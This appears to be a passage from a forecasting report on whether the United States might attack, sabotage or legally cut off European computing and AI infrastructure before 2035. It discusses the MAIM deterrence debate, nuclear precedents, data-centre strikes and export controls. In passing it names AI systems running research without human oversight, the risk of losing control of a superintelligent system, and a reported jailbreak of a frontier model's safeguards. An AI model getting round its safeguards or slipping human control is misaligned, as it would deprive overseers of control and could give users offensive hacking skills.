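The estimates so far rest on how governments have behaved since 1949, a period in which no European ally came close to gaining a decisive advantage over the United States. Some writers think the first country to build a far more capable kind of AI could dominate all the others, and that governments would wreck a foreign project rather than let it succeed. If they are right, past restraint towards allies is a weaker guide to what the United States will do before 2035.

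### The argument for sabotaging a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the most likely route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year, and a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability.

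If only one state had superintelligence, it could invent weapons faster than others could respond. Some of these weapons might let it overpower opponents without touching their nuclear forces, for example by disabling their infrastructure. Others might defeat nuclear deterrence by locating missile submarines or stopping incoming missiles. Rivals would also have reason to fear a state with good intentions, because it might lose control of the system it had built.

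Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that rather than wait, rivals would begin with spying, move on to covert interference and open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres or power plants, though the authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The authors call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can strike first and survive.

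Sabotage of this kind would be a preventive attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND researcher Karl Mueller uses the term for armed force or related means, such as cyberattacks, that weaken an adversary before a possible conflict. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker strikes first because it thinks an attack is coming.

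A state might be tempted to attack a rival's AI project because it is falling behind or because it wants to protect its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to deny rivals the advantages of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or to secure them for themselves. AGI is AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks. The debate about MAIM is mostly about China attacking the United States because it is falling behind. But the United States leads Europe by a wide margin, so if it attacked a European project, it would do so to protect its lead.

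### Objections to the argument

Critics have focused on whether MAIM would deter anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. One of the seven is an unmistakable red line, such as a missile launch, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that recursive self-improvement by AI might move too fast for rivals to notice and respond.

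Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough line. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also think a vague threat can work. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though Washington has never specified which attacks would bring a military response. This is a fair answer on deterrence, but a vague line also leaves a frightened government to decide in a hurry whether someone has crossed it.

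Governments would also struggle to see what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts and in many laboratories at once, and the spying needed to follow it could provoke a crisis. A government might miss a rival's breakthrough and end up dominated, or attack because of a breakthrough that had not happened.

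Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but say they come with any race to superintelligence. They propose inspections, which rivals would accept under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Owners can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere, and developers may train future systems across many scattered sites. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis between the United States and China, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too big and produce too much heat to move underground easily, and that protecting them would take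 the owner time and money. They think even a delay would be useful, because it would slow a bid for dominance and show how seriously other states took it.

The risk of escalation may be the greatest deterrent to an attack on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would take an enormous risk by sabotaging an American laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger of war, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. Others would reduce the incentive to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a more resilient AI industry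 would help deter conflict over AI.

The most important objection for Europe is that superintelligence may not bring dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker could never test a disarming first strike in advance, and a defender could counter it with decoys, disconnected command systems and other ways of delivering a bomb. If he is right, the United States would remain safe from conquest even if Europe built superintelligence first, so it would have much less reason to attack.

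But leaders act on what they believe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack. They quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America leads "China, and all others". The "others" evidently include Europe, although he did not present Europe as a threat.

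In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney applies the argument to the United States and China and estimates the probability of each step. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then use sabotage or force to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. The first two give a 42 per cent chance of a serious Chinese attack, whether or not the United States backed down.

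Most of the critics are asking whether MAIM would keep the peace, and if they are right that it would not, attacks could still happen. Poor observation and vague red lines make deterrence less reliable, but they also make mistaken attacks more likely. The objections that lower the chance of an attack are the doubts about dominance, the limited effect of sabotage and the fear of escalation.

### What would have to change for Europe

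Delaney says the logic applies to any two rival countries. The United States and its European allies are not rivals in that sense, and at least three things would have to change before the United States had the same reason to attack Europe that China might have to attack the United States.

A European project that trailed the Americans by up to a year, as European models did in 2025, would give the United States no European lead to prevent. It could catch up if an algorithmic breakthrough made compute less important, or if several governments pooled their money and chips for years. American regulation or an accident might also slow the American companies. None of this is impossible by 2034, but a new European project would have to get permission for its data centres, build them and overtake companies that were still advancing.

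Washington would also have to distrust the project's purpose or its security. Losing control of the system is a more plausible worry than conquest, since few Americans fear that France or Germany would use superintelligence to conquer them. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state began a recursion, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned". China or Russia could also steal the model from a European laboratory with weak security. Both fears could arise even while the US and Europe were on good terms.

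Finally, the president would have to believe that pressure would fail or take too long. A European project would probably depend on American chips and software, and its host governments on American protection. Washington could threaten to withdraw all of these before it considered sabotage. It might also prefer to steal the model, since a copy would do more to keep it level with a European laboratory than destroying the laboratory's computers. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, described stealing model weights as arguably a kind of attack because it narrows the gap between states, but theft alone does not count as an attack in this forecast.

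Meeting some of these conditions makes others less likely. A project close enough to the frontier to alarm Washington would probably have had American suppliers, investors and researchers, so the US government would have learned of it early and had years to apply pressure. A sudden breakthrough would leave less time for that, but American officials would also be less certain of what the Europeans had achieved.

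Europe could also become a target because of a rival elsewhere. MIRI recommends drawing the red line much earlier than recursive self-improvement, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. A government determined to stop new AI chips everywhere would first consider attacking ASML's factory in Veldhoven, which builds chipmaking machines. Since American companies need those machines too, an attack would make sense only if Washington wanted to halt AI development worldwide, or if the Dutch dropped their export limits and supplied an enemy in wartime.

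### European threats and American reassurance

Some proposals would have Europe issue the threats. In a plan that circulated online in 2026, France, Britain and other European states would push for an international organisation to hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few remote facilities. If the leading powers refused to join, European governments would warn that some AI developments might lead them to intervene. They would keep the conditions for acting on this threat vague and strengthen the French and British nuclear forces that back it.

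Threatening sabotage is meant to force cooperation before anyone wins the AI race, and Europeans have an interest in that because they are unlikely to win. But a European threat to sabotage American data centres would give Washington a motive to attack that it now lacks. Mueller notes that a government can protect its AI industry by attacking an opponent's ability to strike, as well as by building defences. If Britain or France disabled an American training run, the United States might attack European computers in response. It would also stop treating the attacker as an ally.

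The plan would also make it harder to decide which strikes count as attacks. Its rules would let members of the new organisation shut down its compute and, in extreme cases, let capable states bomb its facilities. If France hosted a facility and had accepted these rules by treaty, an American strike that followed them might have France's valid consent, and so not count in this forecast. A strike that broke the rules would still count.

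A state with a large lead could instead try to reassure other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could make public promises that it would harm itself by breaking, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its models behave. More ambitious measures would make such threats difficult or impossible to carry out.

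The paper gives two reasons why others might not believe these promises. A penalty that seems heavy today could look trivial to a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful, and the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or leave office. Greenland is an example of the second problem, because the United States had recognized Danish sovereignty there and this did not restrain a later president.

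Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier if other states are unsure that dominance is possible or that the United States would abuse it. Europe could use the same measures to reassure the United States. A European consortium that alarmed Washington could admit American inspectors, adopt American security standards or share its models. Mueller expects reassurance to be more promising between the United States and countries other than China, and NATO members have long shared secrets. Europe could therefore ease American fears in ways that China largely could not.

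### How governments treated other countries' nuclear programmes

Nuclear history is the best test of whether states attack to stop a rival from getting ahead, because nuclear weapons also threatened to transform the balance of power. In 2010 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a statistical study of attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to 2000.

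Fuhrmann and Kreps compared pairs of states year by year to see whether one had attacked the other's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Including plans that leaders rejected makes the study more useful, because attacks are rare and rejected plans are also evidence of motive. They found that the risk rose with an earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and sharply different foreign-policy interests. States were most likely to attack, or consider it, when a particular country's nuclear weapons would threaten them, and the spread of nuclear technology alone was not enough to prompt this.

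The countries that attacked each other's nuclear programmes were enemies, and usually had fought a war or were fighting one. Britain and the United States attacked Germany's programme during the Second World War. Iran bombed Iraq's reactor site in 1980 and Israel destroyed the reactor in 1981, Iraq repeatedly hit Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's programme before its first test in October 1964, and the Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea's in 1994. The American bombing of Iran in June 2025 falls outside the study's period but fits the same pattern. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's programme as an analogy for MAIM.

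Western Europe scores low on all three risk factors. The United States has not fought a major west European state since 1945, the governments there are democracies, and their foreign policies are still much closer to US policy than Iran's or North Korea's are. Foreign policy alignment could change fastest, because a dispute over trade, Greenland or Iran can weaken it within a year or two, while a European government would take longer to become an autocracy.

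Being an ally does not always protect a country from attack. In November 1943 American aircraft bombed the Vemork plant in Norway, an ally under German occupation. The plant produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The raid killed about 20 Norwegian civilians, and Norway's government in exile protested that nobody had consulted it. A treaty of alliance also offers little protection once the two governments have become enemies. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking nuclear sites in China, although their 1950 treaty of alliance was still in force. Their relations had collapsed years before, and their soldiers had fought on the border that March.

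The United States opposed the nuclear programmes of several real allies without attacking them. It cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 and restored it in 1958, after the British had built their own hydrogen bomb. In the 1970s it warned South Korea that a weapons programme would endanger American protection. Taiwan closed its programme in 1988 under American pressure, after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. An ally's dependence can make sabotage unnecessary, as it did in Taiwan, where Washington used what it learned from its source to have the programme shut down.

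### The refusal of large computers to France

The closest precedent is the US attempt to slow the nuclear weapons programme of France, a European ally, by withholding computers. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and then began work on a hydrogen bomb, which required much more calculation. President de Gaulle wanted a nuclear force independent of the United States, but American officials thought separate national forces were dangerous and might encourage West Germany to want one.

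In April 1964 President Johnson's government adopted a policy of not helping France develop nuclear warheads or the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and the policy covered sales by private companies. Over the next two years Washington held up exports of the largest American computers to the French atomic energy commission, including the Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. The partial test ban treaty of 1963 also gave Washington a legal argument, because it forbade members to assist other countries' atmospheric tests and France had not joined.

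The refusal annoyed the French but did not stop them. In 1966 the government launched the Plan Calcul to build up a national computer industry, partly because of the embargo and partly because the American company General Electric had taken over the French computer maker Bull. Washington later allowed large computers into France for civilian work, but French accounts describe weapons engineers getting time on such a computer through a commercial firm. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

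The French nuclear weapons programme suggests that strategic disagreement with an ally is not enough to bring an American attack. In 1966, during the dispute over the programme, de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command and told American forces to leave the country. Yet there is no known American plan to bomb or sabotage the programme, and by the early 1970s the Nixon administration was secretly helping it.

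The French case is good evidence that when an ally builds something the United States dislikes, it first tries to withhold what the ally needs, and that it may tolerate the result if this fails. It is weaker evidence about how the United States would respond to superintelligence. The French bomb did not threaten to make France dominant, so American leaders could wait years to see whether the embargo worked. They could not wait that long if they believed that a European laboratory was months away from irreversible dominance or from losing control of its system.

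Someone in Washington could cite the embargo's failure to argue that only force would stop a determined ally. But France got its bomb and the alliance survived, which suggests American fears about allied technology can fade once the technology exists. Britain's experience was similar. The attack at La Seyne-sur-Mer remains the exception among friendly states, but the suspected attacker feared Iraq, the reactor's buyer, rather than France.

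### Data centres as targets in the war with Iran

The war with Iran has shown that a state will attack commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. Amazon reported direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third in Bahrain from a strike nearby. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage.

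Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing a region into separate groups of data centres, so customers can carry on if one fails. Amazon had three such groups in the Emirates, and the strikes impaired two of them. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem reported disruption. Amazon warned that repairs would take time and advised customers to move their work to other regions. The outages lasted well over 24 hours, so the same damage in Europe would meet the threshold for an attack.

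Press reports that March also described an air strike on a Tehran building that housed a data centre of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays members of the armed forces. American or Israeli forces presumably carried it out. The bank's military role is enough to explain the strike, and nothing in the reports suggested that it was meant to slow Iranian AI.

These strikes make an attack on computing infrastructure in a future war more likely than it looked in 2025. They showed that civilian ownership gives a data centre little protection, that relatively cheap weapons can disable one, and that nearby backups may fail together. They also weaken the assumption that an attacker would target only bases, weapons and leaders. The one-in-ten share used for open attacks is therefore less generous than it seemed, though still reasonable for a limited attack on an ally.

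Iran's strikes in the Gulf are very weak evidence about whether Washington would attack Europe. Iran was already under bombardment, and it hit an American company's property in countries that hosted American forces. If the United States attacked Frankfurt or Dublin, it would be attacking places where many of the largest data centres belong to its own companies. The Gulf strikes also weren't preventive attacks on AI, since the most visible victims were banks and apps. For Europe, they are better evidence of what Russia might do in a war with NATO.

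### How much this motive adds

The chance that the United States attacks Europe to stop a dangerous AI project depends on four uncertain steps, and the figures for them are judgements. There is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that a European-controlled project will be near the frontier by 2034. If one were, there might be a 15 per cent chance that Washington would see it as an intolerable danger, and then a 15 per cent chance that it would conclude that pressure could not stop the project in time. There might then be only a 30 per cent chance that the president would order an attack that did enough harm to count. Multiplying these figures gives a little under 0.1 per cent.

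Doubling the probability of each of the four steps raises the result sixteenfold, to about 1 per cent. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and thinks it would decide which countries survive, could defend figures that high. But that person should probably also expect American companies to build it first, which lowers the chance of a European project worth attacking.

The historical rates cannot reflect a motive that did not exist before, so this risk needs a separate allowance. The covert estimate already includes one, since its annual rate was doubled partly because of AI. The doubling added between one and two and a half percentage points to the chance of a covert attack on computing infrastructure, at least as much as the higher of the two earlier figures.

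## Legal shut-off as the cheaper instrument

In the 1960s the US government could slow the French nuclear programme only by refusing to sell France new computers. Today European governments and companies rent much of their computing from American firms, so the US government can also cut off services they already use. A president who can stop a service with a legal order has less reason to bomb or hack the data centre it runs in. But such an order works only on services within reach of American law, and Europe is trying to build more services outside it.

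### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Covering foreigners inside the country follows an old principle of American export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

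Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Presumably Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

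The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and Mythos is exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, so a serious jailbreak could give anyone those skills. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had warned the government. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

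The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. *Anthropic Export Controls*, from the minor news site AZB, reports that the government had earlier let selected organisations inside the United States use Mythos 5. It adds that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

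The order did not target Europe. It covered foreigners of every nationality, the apparent worry was hacking, and Americans lost both models too. But it took effect within hours, and allies got no exemption. British users lost Fable with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before the release. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's, which limited the harm. Switching may not always be possible, since the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners.

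### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump targeted an institution in Europe more directly, signing an order that imposed sanctions over investigations of Americans and Israelis by the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The first person sanctioned was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who then lost his Microsoft email account. According to court staff cited in Quell (2025), *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

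Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. This does not contradict the staff's account, because Microsoft could have disconnected one official while still serving the court. A Microsoft spokesperson said talks with the court had led to the official's disconnection and attributed it to the court's own choices, according to ChannelNews' *Les sanctions de Trump paralysent la Cour pénale internationale*.

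The dispute reached the British parliament in February 2026, when Microsoft's Hugh Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that the decision had been the court's, "not Microsoft's" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward answered, "We did," and added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, but still maintained that the court decided who had access.

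In both versions, Khan lost his account because of American sanctions. If the court did disconnect him, Washington got its result without Microsoft having to act, which makes this kind of pressure harder to resist. European companies have also sometimes gone further than the law requires. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada. In NPR's *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (2026), she said that the French insurer AXA refuses to pay her medical claims although it has no legal duty to follow the American sanctions.

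On 9 October 2026 the United States put the whole court on its sanctions list but issued licences that exempt some dealings. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, one licence lets American companies keep supplying internet services, business software, data storage and related cloud services, with no end date. The licence for most other services, such as rent and utilities, expires on 7 April 2027. A government statement in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) describes the period until then as time for the court's member states to address American concerns.

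Washington could have cut off the International Criminal Court's cloud services but chose not to. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar at Georgetown University, thinks it held back to avoid giving Europe's digital sovereignty movement "more ammunition", according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had reportedly told diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch", meaning an American order to disable services for European customers. If Washington worries that a lawful shut-off would drive customers away, it has much more reason to worry that sabotage would.

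The US government was less careful with a small Italian hosting collective, Autistici/Inventati. In August the State Department declared the group a terrorist organisation, accusing it of running digital infrastructure for violent far-left cells. Italy had made no such finding. The collective lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and its account at an Italian bank, and announced within days that it was closing. It was probably far too small to meet the forecast's threshold for harm, but it is the clearest example of sanctions shutting down a European computing provider, which might otherwise have been done by cyberattack.

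### Satellite images for Ukraine

Washington has also withheld technology from a country at war. In March 2025, after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, Ukraine temporarily lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar. Dawn's *US cloud dominance risks European security* (2026) quotes Katja Bego of Chatham House: "If you can do this to Kyiv, you can do it to London".

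The comparison is only partly fair. Ukraine had been getting the images through a US government programme, so Washington was suspending its own aid, whereas a British ministry buys its cloud services under a commercial contract. Ukraine is also outside the area this forecast covers. Still, an American president was willing to put a friendly country's soldiers at greater risk to change its government's policy, and he could do so without attacking anything.

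### What the law allows

The sanctions on the court are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the act to freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to do business with them. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that decision. Companies outside the United States may also be liable if they cause an American firm to break the rules, for instance by sending a payment through a US bank. The US government can also sanction these companies for supporting someone already under sanctions.

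Sanctions can be imposed in stages. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia, and Amazon and Google stopped taking new Russian cloud customers. The US government waited until 2024 to ban cloud services for some kinds of business software. Since it moved this gradually against Russia, it would probably not begin a dispute with Germany by switching off every American cloud service there.

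The second power is export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a licence for a type of product, a destination or a particular customer. The Foreign Direct Product Rule can extend these controls to foreign-made goods if the maker used certain American technology or if its factory's main equipment was produced with such technology. In 2020 Washington used the rule to stop TSMC making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It could use the rule in the same way to stop a chip made in Taiwan from reaching a laboratory in Paris.

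The CLOUD Act of 2018 often comes up in the same discussions, but it gives nobody the power to switch a service off. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when American authorities have a valid legal order. A Microsoft executive was talking about this kind of access when he declined to assure the French Senate that European data was safe from the US government. Customers can keep the US government from reading their files by encrypting them with a key that the provider does not hold, but encryption does not help if the provider closes the account.

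### Chips and the machines that make them

Legal powers work much more slowly on hardware that Europeans already own. A ban on sales would block replacements and expansion but would not disable the chips already installed in JUPITER and LUMI. Nvidia, which designed JUPITER's chips, has said its chips contain no kill switch. The EU's planned gigafactories are at the greatest risk before they open, because Washington could refuse the licences for their chips.

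Chip plants depend on a steady flow of spare parts, software and visiting engineers, much of it from American equipment makers. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip plants in China, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. A similar ban on supporting a plant in Dresden would probably cut its output over weeks or months.

A remote shut-off might stop the most advanced chipmaking machines much faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that it had told Dutch officials so. The report is unconfirmed, and because ASML is a Dutch company, Washington would need its cooperation or the Dutch government's to use this capability. It would also have few targets in Europe, where the main plant using EUV machines is Intel's in Ireland. Secretly ordering ASML to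 disable a machine would be a covert attack if the harm was large enough, whereas refusing to service it would be a legal shut-off.

| What Washington could stop | Power | Likely time before it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an American AI model | Export controls | Hours |
| Cloud services for a named customer | Sanctions | Days, unless a licence exempts them |
| Updates and licences for American software on local servers | Sanctions or export controls | About a month |
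| Servicing of chipmaking machines | Export controls | Weeks or months |
| New AI chips | Export controls | Months for planned sites, years for existing ones |

The times for servicing and chips are judgements.

American pressure on a European AI laboratory has so far been about trade, and has threatened the laboratory's sales in the United States rather than its computers. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in retaliation for EU digital rules, and reportedly named Mistral alongside SAP and Spotify.

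### How far European defence relies on American clouds

A study published in April 2026 by the Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, found that 23 of 28 countries (the 27 EU members and the United Kingdom) used American cloud services for defence and security. Desmarais (2026) explains in *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* that the researchers reviewed procurement notices above a minimum value and searched defence websites for "cloud" and the names of the main American providers.

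The institute rated 16 countries, including Germany, Poland, Denmark and the United Kingdom, at high risk of a shut-off because they use American services directly. It rated seven more, including France, Italy and the Netherlands, at medium risk because their European contractors build on American technology. Only Austria had a lower risk. The researchers could not find enough data on Bulgaria, Cyprus, Malta and Sweden, so the finding is that 23 of the 24 countries with enough data were at high or medium risk.

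They call this a conservative estimate, since many defence contracts are secret. It may still exaggerate the danger in some countries. A procurement notice can show that a ministry buys an American service, but often not whether the service is used for payroll or for commanding troops. Losing a payroll system would be a nuisance rather than a military disaster. The institute also campaigns for European alternatives. The study is good evidence that the dependence is widespread, but weak evidence of how much damage a shut-off would do.

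American providers have responded by offering "sovereign" clouds, which keep data and day-to-day supervision in Europe. Amazon describes its version as "physically and logically separate" and says that all its components are in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems* (2026). Microsoft promises to go to court to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services. Milward told MPs that Microsoft also sells a system that can run some kinds of work for a time while disconnected from the rest of its cloud.

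Cori Crider, who runs the institute, calls such offers "sovereign-washing" because American companies could not update the software if sanctions forbade it. One of her researchers cites a Swedish estimate that the software would work for up to 30 days before its licences expired. The report also says that even systems with no connection to the provider's global network need regular updates and maintenance, according to Sawers (2026), in *Europe’s armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds*.

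The critics are right about a long dispute, because a data centre in Germany with an American parent company is still within reach of American law. The sovereign clouds would help in a short dispute, because a month would give a government time to move its most important files and diplomats time to reach a settlement. Microsoft's promise to sue would help less, since a court case can take months and Anthropic complied with its order the same day.

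A provider can choose to cut off a government customer in Europe. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud and AI services, without any government ordering it to, after finding evidence that supported part of a *Guardian* investigation, including evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Proton, which sells alternatives to American services, surveyed 1,500 British, French and German firms. Of these, 74 per cent were at least somewhat worried about a kill switch, and more than half thought they could not last more than a day without cloud services, according to ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear*.

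### Europe's attempts to become independent

European institutions have begun to replace American software, starting with the parts that are easiest to replace. The International Criminal Court switched from Microsoft's office programs to a German package, openDesk. Austria's armed forces reportedly removed Microsoft Office from 16,000 workstations. Belgium has its own messaging system for government communications.

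Larger projects will take longer. The Dutch defence ministry is working with the telecoms company KPN and the French contractor Thales on a military cloud without American providers. The European Defence Agency plans to have a data-sharing platform that does not depend on the US by 2030. IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* reports that defence officials have warned against moving too fast and estimate that European cloud and AI technology is eight to ten years behind American systems. If they are right and Europe advances at the pace the Americans did, it will reach today's American level between 2034 and 2036.

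The EU could also use its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. Belgium has called for blocking measures to protect the court. The statute might make a French insurer or a Dutch bank hesitate to comply, but it could not make a company in Seattle restore a service that American law forbids it to supply.

None of these projects removes Europe's dependence on American chips. Europe is therefore likely to become independent in office software and storage first, and in the hardware for training large AI models last. By 2034 the US government will probably have lost some of its power to halt the work of European governments suddenly, but kept most of its power to slow a European AI project over several years.

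### Effect on the risk of an attack

For most purposes short of war, legal pressure is a better tool than force. If the US destroyed a hyperscaler's data centre, an American company would lose its building, machines and customers' trust. In a shut-off, the company would lose sales and some of that trust, but it would keep the property and could resume the service later, as Anthropic did. Washington can also exempt whatever it wants to spare, which is hard to do with a bomb or malicious code.

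Sanctions do not always replace force, however. The United States imposed them on Iraq, Iran and Venezuela for years before attacking each of them. A broad shut-off against a European ally could even make an attack more likely, since the ally would retaliate and might expel American troops, leaving Washington with less to lose by attacking. But those three governments were adversaries that had survived years of pressure, and none relied on American technology as heavily as Europe does. When allies have defied Washington, it has usually accepted whatever pressure could achieve rather than use force.

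Further small shut-offs are almost certain before 2035, because several have happened in the past two years. A broad shut-off, in which a European government or most customers in a European country lost a hyperscaler's services for at least a day, is much less likely. A reasonable estimate is about 10 per cent. Washington did not take that step during the Greenland crisis, and it made a special effort to spare the court's cloud services.

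Washington has had easier options than force since 1949, as Suez showed, so the historical rates of attack already reflect much of the advantage of legal pressure. Lowering those rates again would count that advantage twice. But American leverage over computing is now unusually strong, which should reduce the share of covert attacks that hit computing infrastructure. A covert cyberattack would often aim to stop a service that Washington could stop by law, so the two methods are close substitutes. If Europe's dependence stayed as it is, a fair estimate of that share would be one in six, down from one in four.

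European independence would push the share of covert attacks that hit computing back up. As a rough estimate, assume that sabotage is tempting only where a legal shut-off would not work quickly, and that European providers' share of the cloud market measures how much computing that covers. Their market share is about 15 per cent today. If it rose steadily to 20 per cent by the end of 2034, it would average about a sixth above today's level, and about one in five covert attacks would hit computing. If it rose to the Commission's target of 30 per cent instead, it would average 50 per cent above today's level, and the estimate would return to one in four.

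So the lack of any need for force is likely to remain the larger effect through 2034, unless Europe comes close to its target. Synergy's chief analyst doubts that market shares will change much, and European providers would still need American chips. Using one in five instead of one in four lowers the chance of a covert attack on European computing infrastructure from 2–6 per cent to about 2–5 per cent.

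The measure is least reliable for an advanced AI project on European-owned machines. Such a project might already have all the chips it needed, so a ban on new chips would come too late if Washington thought the project dangerous and close to success. Washington would then have its strongest motive to attack when legal pressure was least effective. The small separate estimate for a European project near the frontier already includes this case, and doubling Europe's share of the ordinary cloud market would not make it much more likely.

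The share for open attacks should stay at one in ten. An American president who was ready to bomb an ally would probably have tried sanctions already, so the option of sanctions does little to help predict which targets would come next. The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are also a reason to raise the share, and this offsets any small reduction the legal alternative would justify.

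## Writing out the scenarios that could lead to an attack

Past rates don't show how an attack on a European computing site would come about. Five paths are plausible: a dispute that escalates, a European AI project that alarms Washington, wartime destruction to keep equipment from an enemy, a cyber operation against someone who uses European servers, and an operation elsewhere that accidentally spreads to Europe. Each requires several steps to happen in sequence. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable, because every detail has to come true, so it helps to ask where each path would most likely stop.

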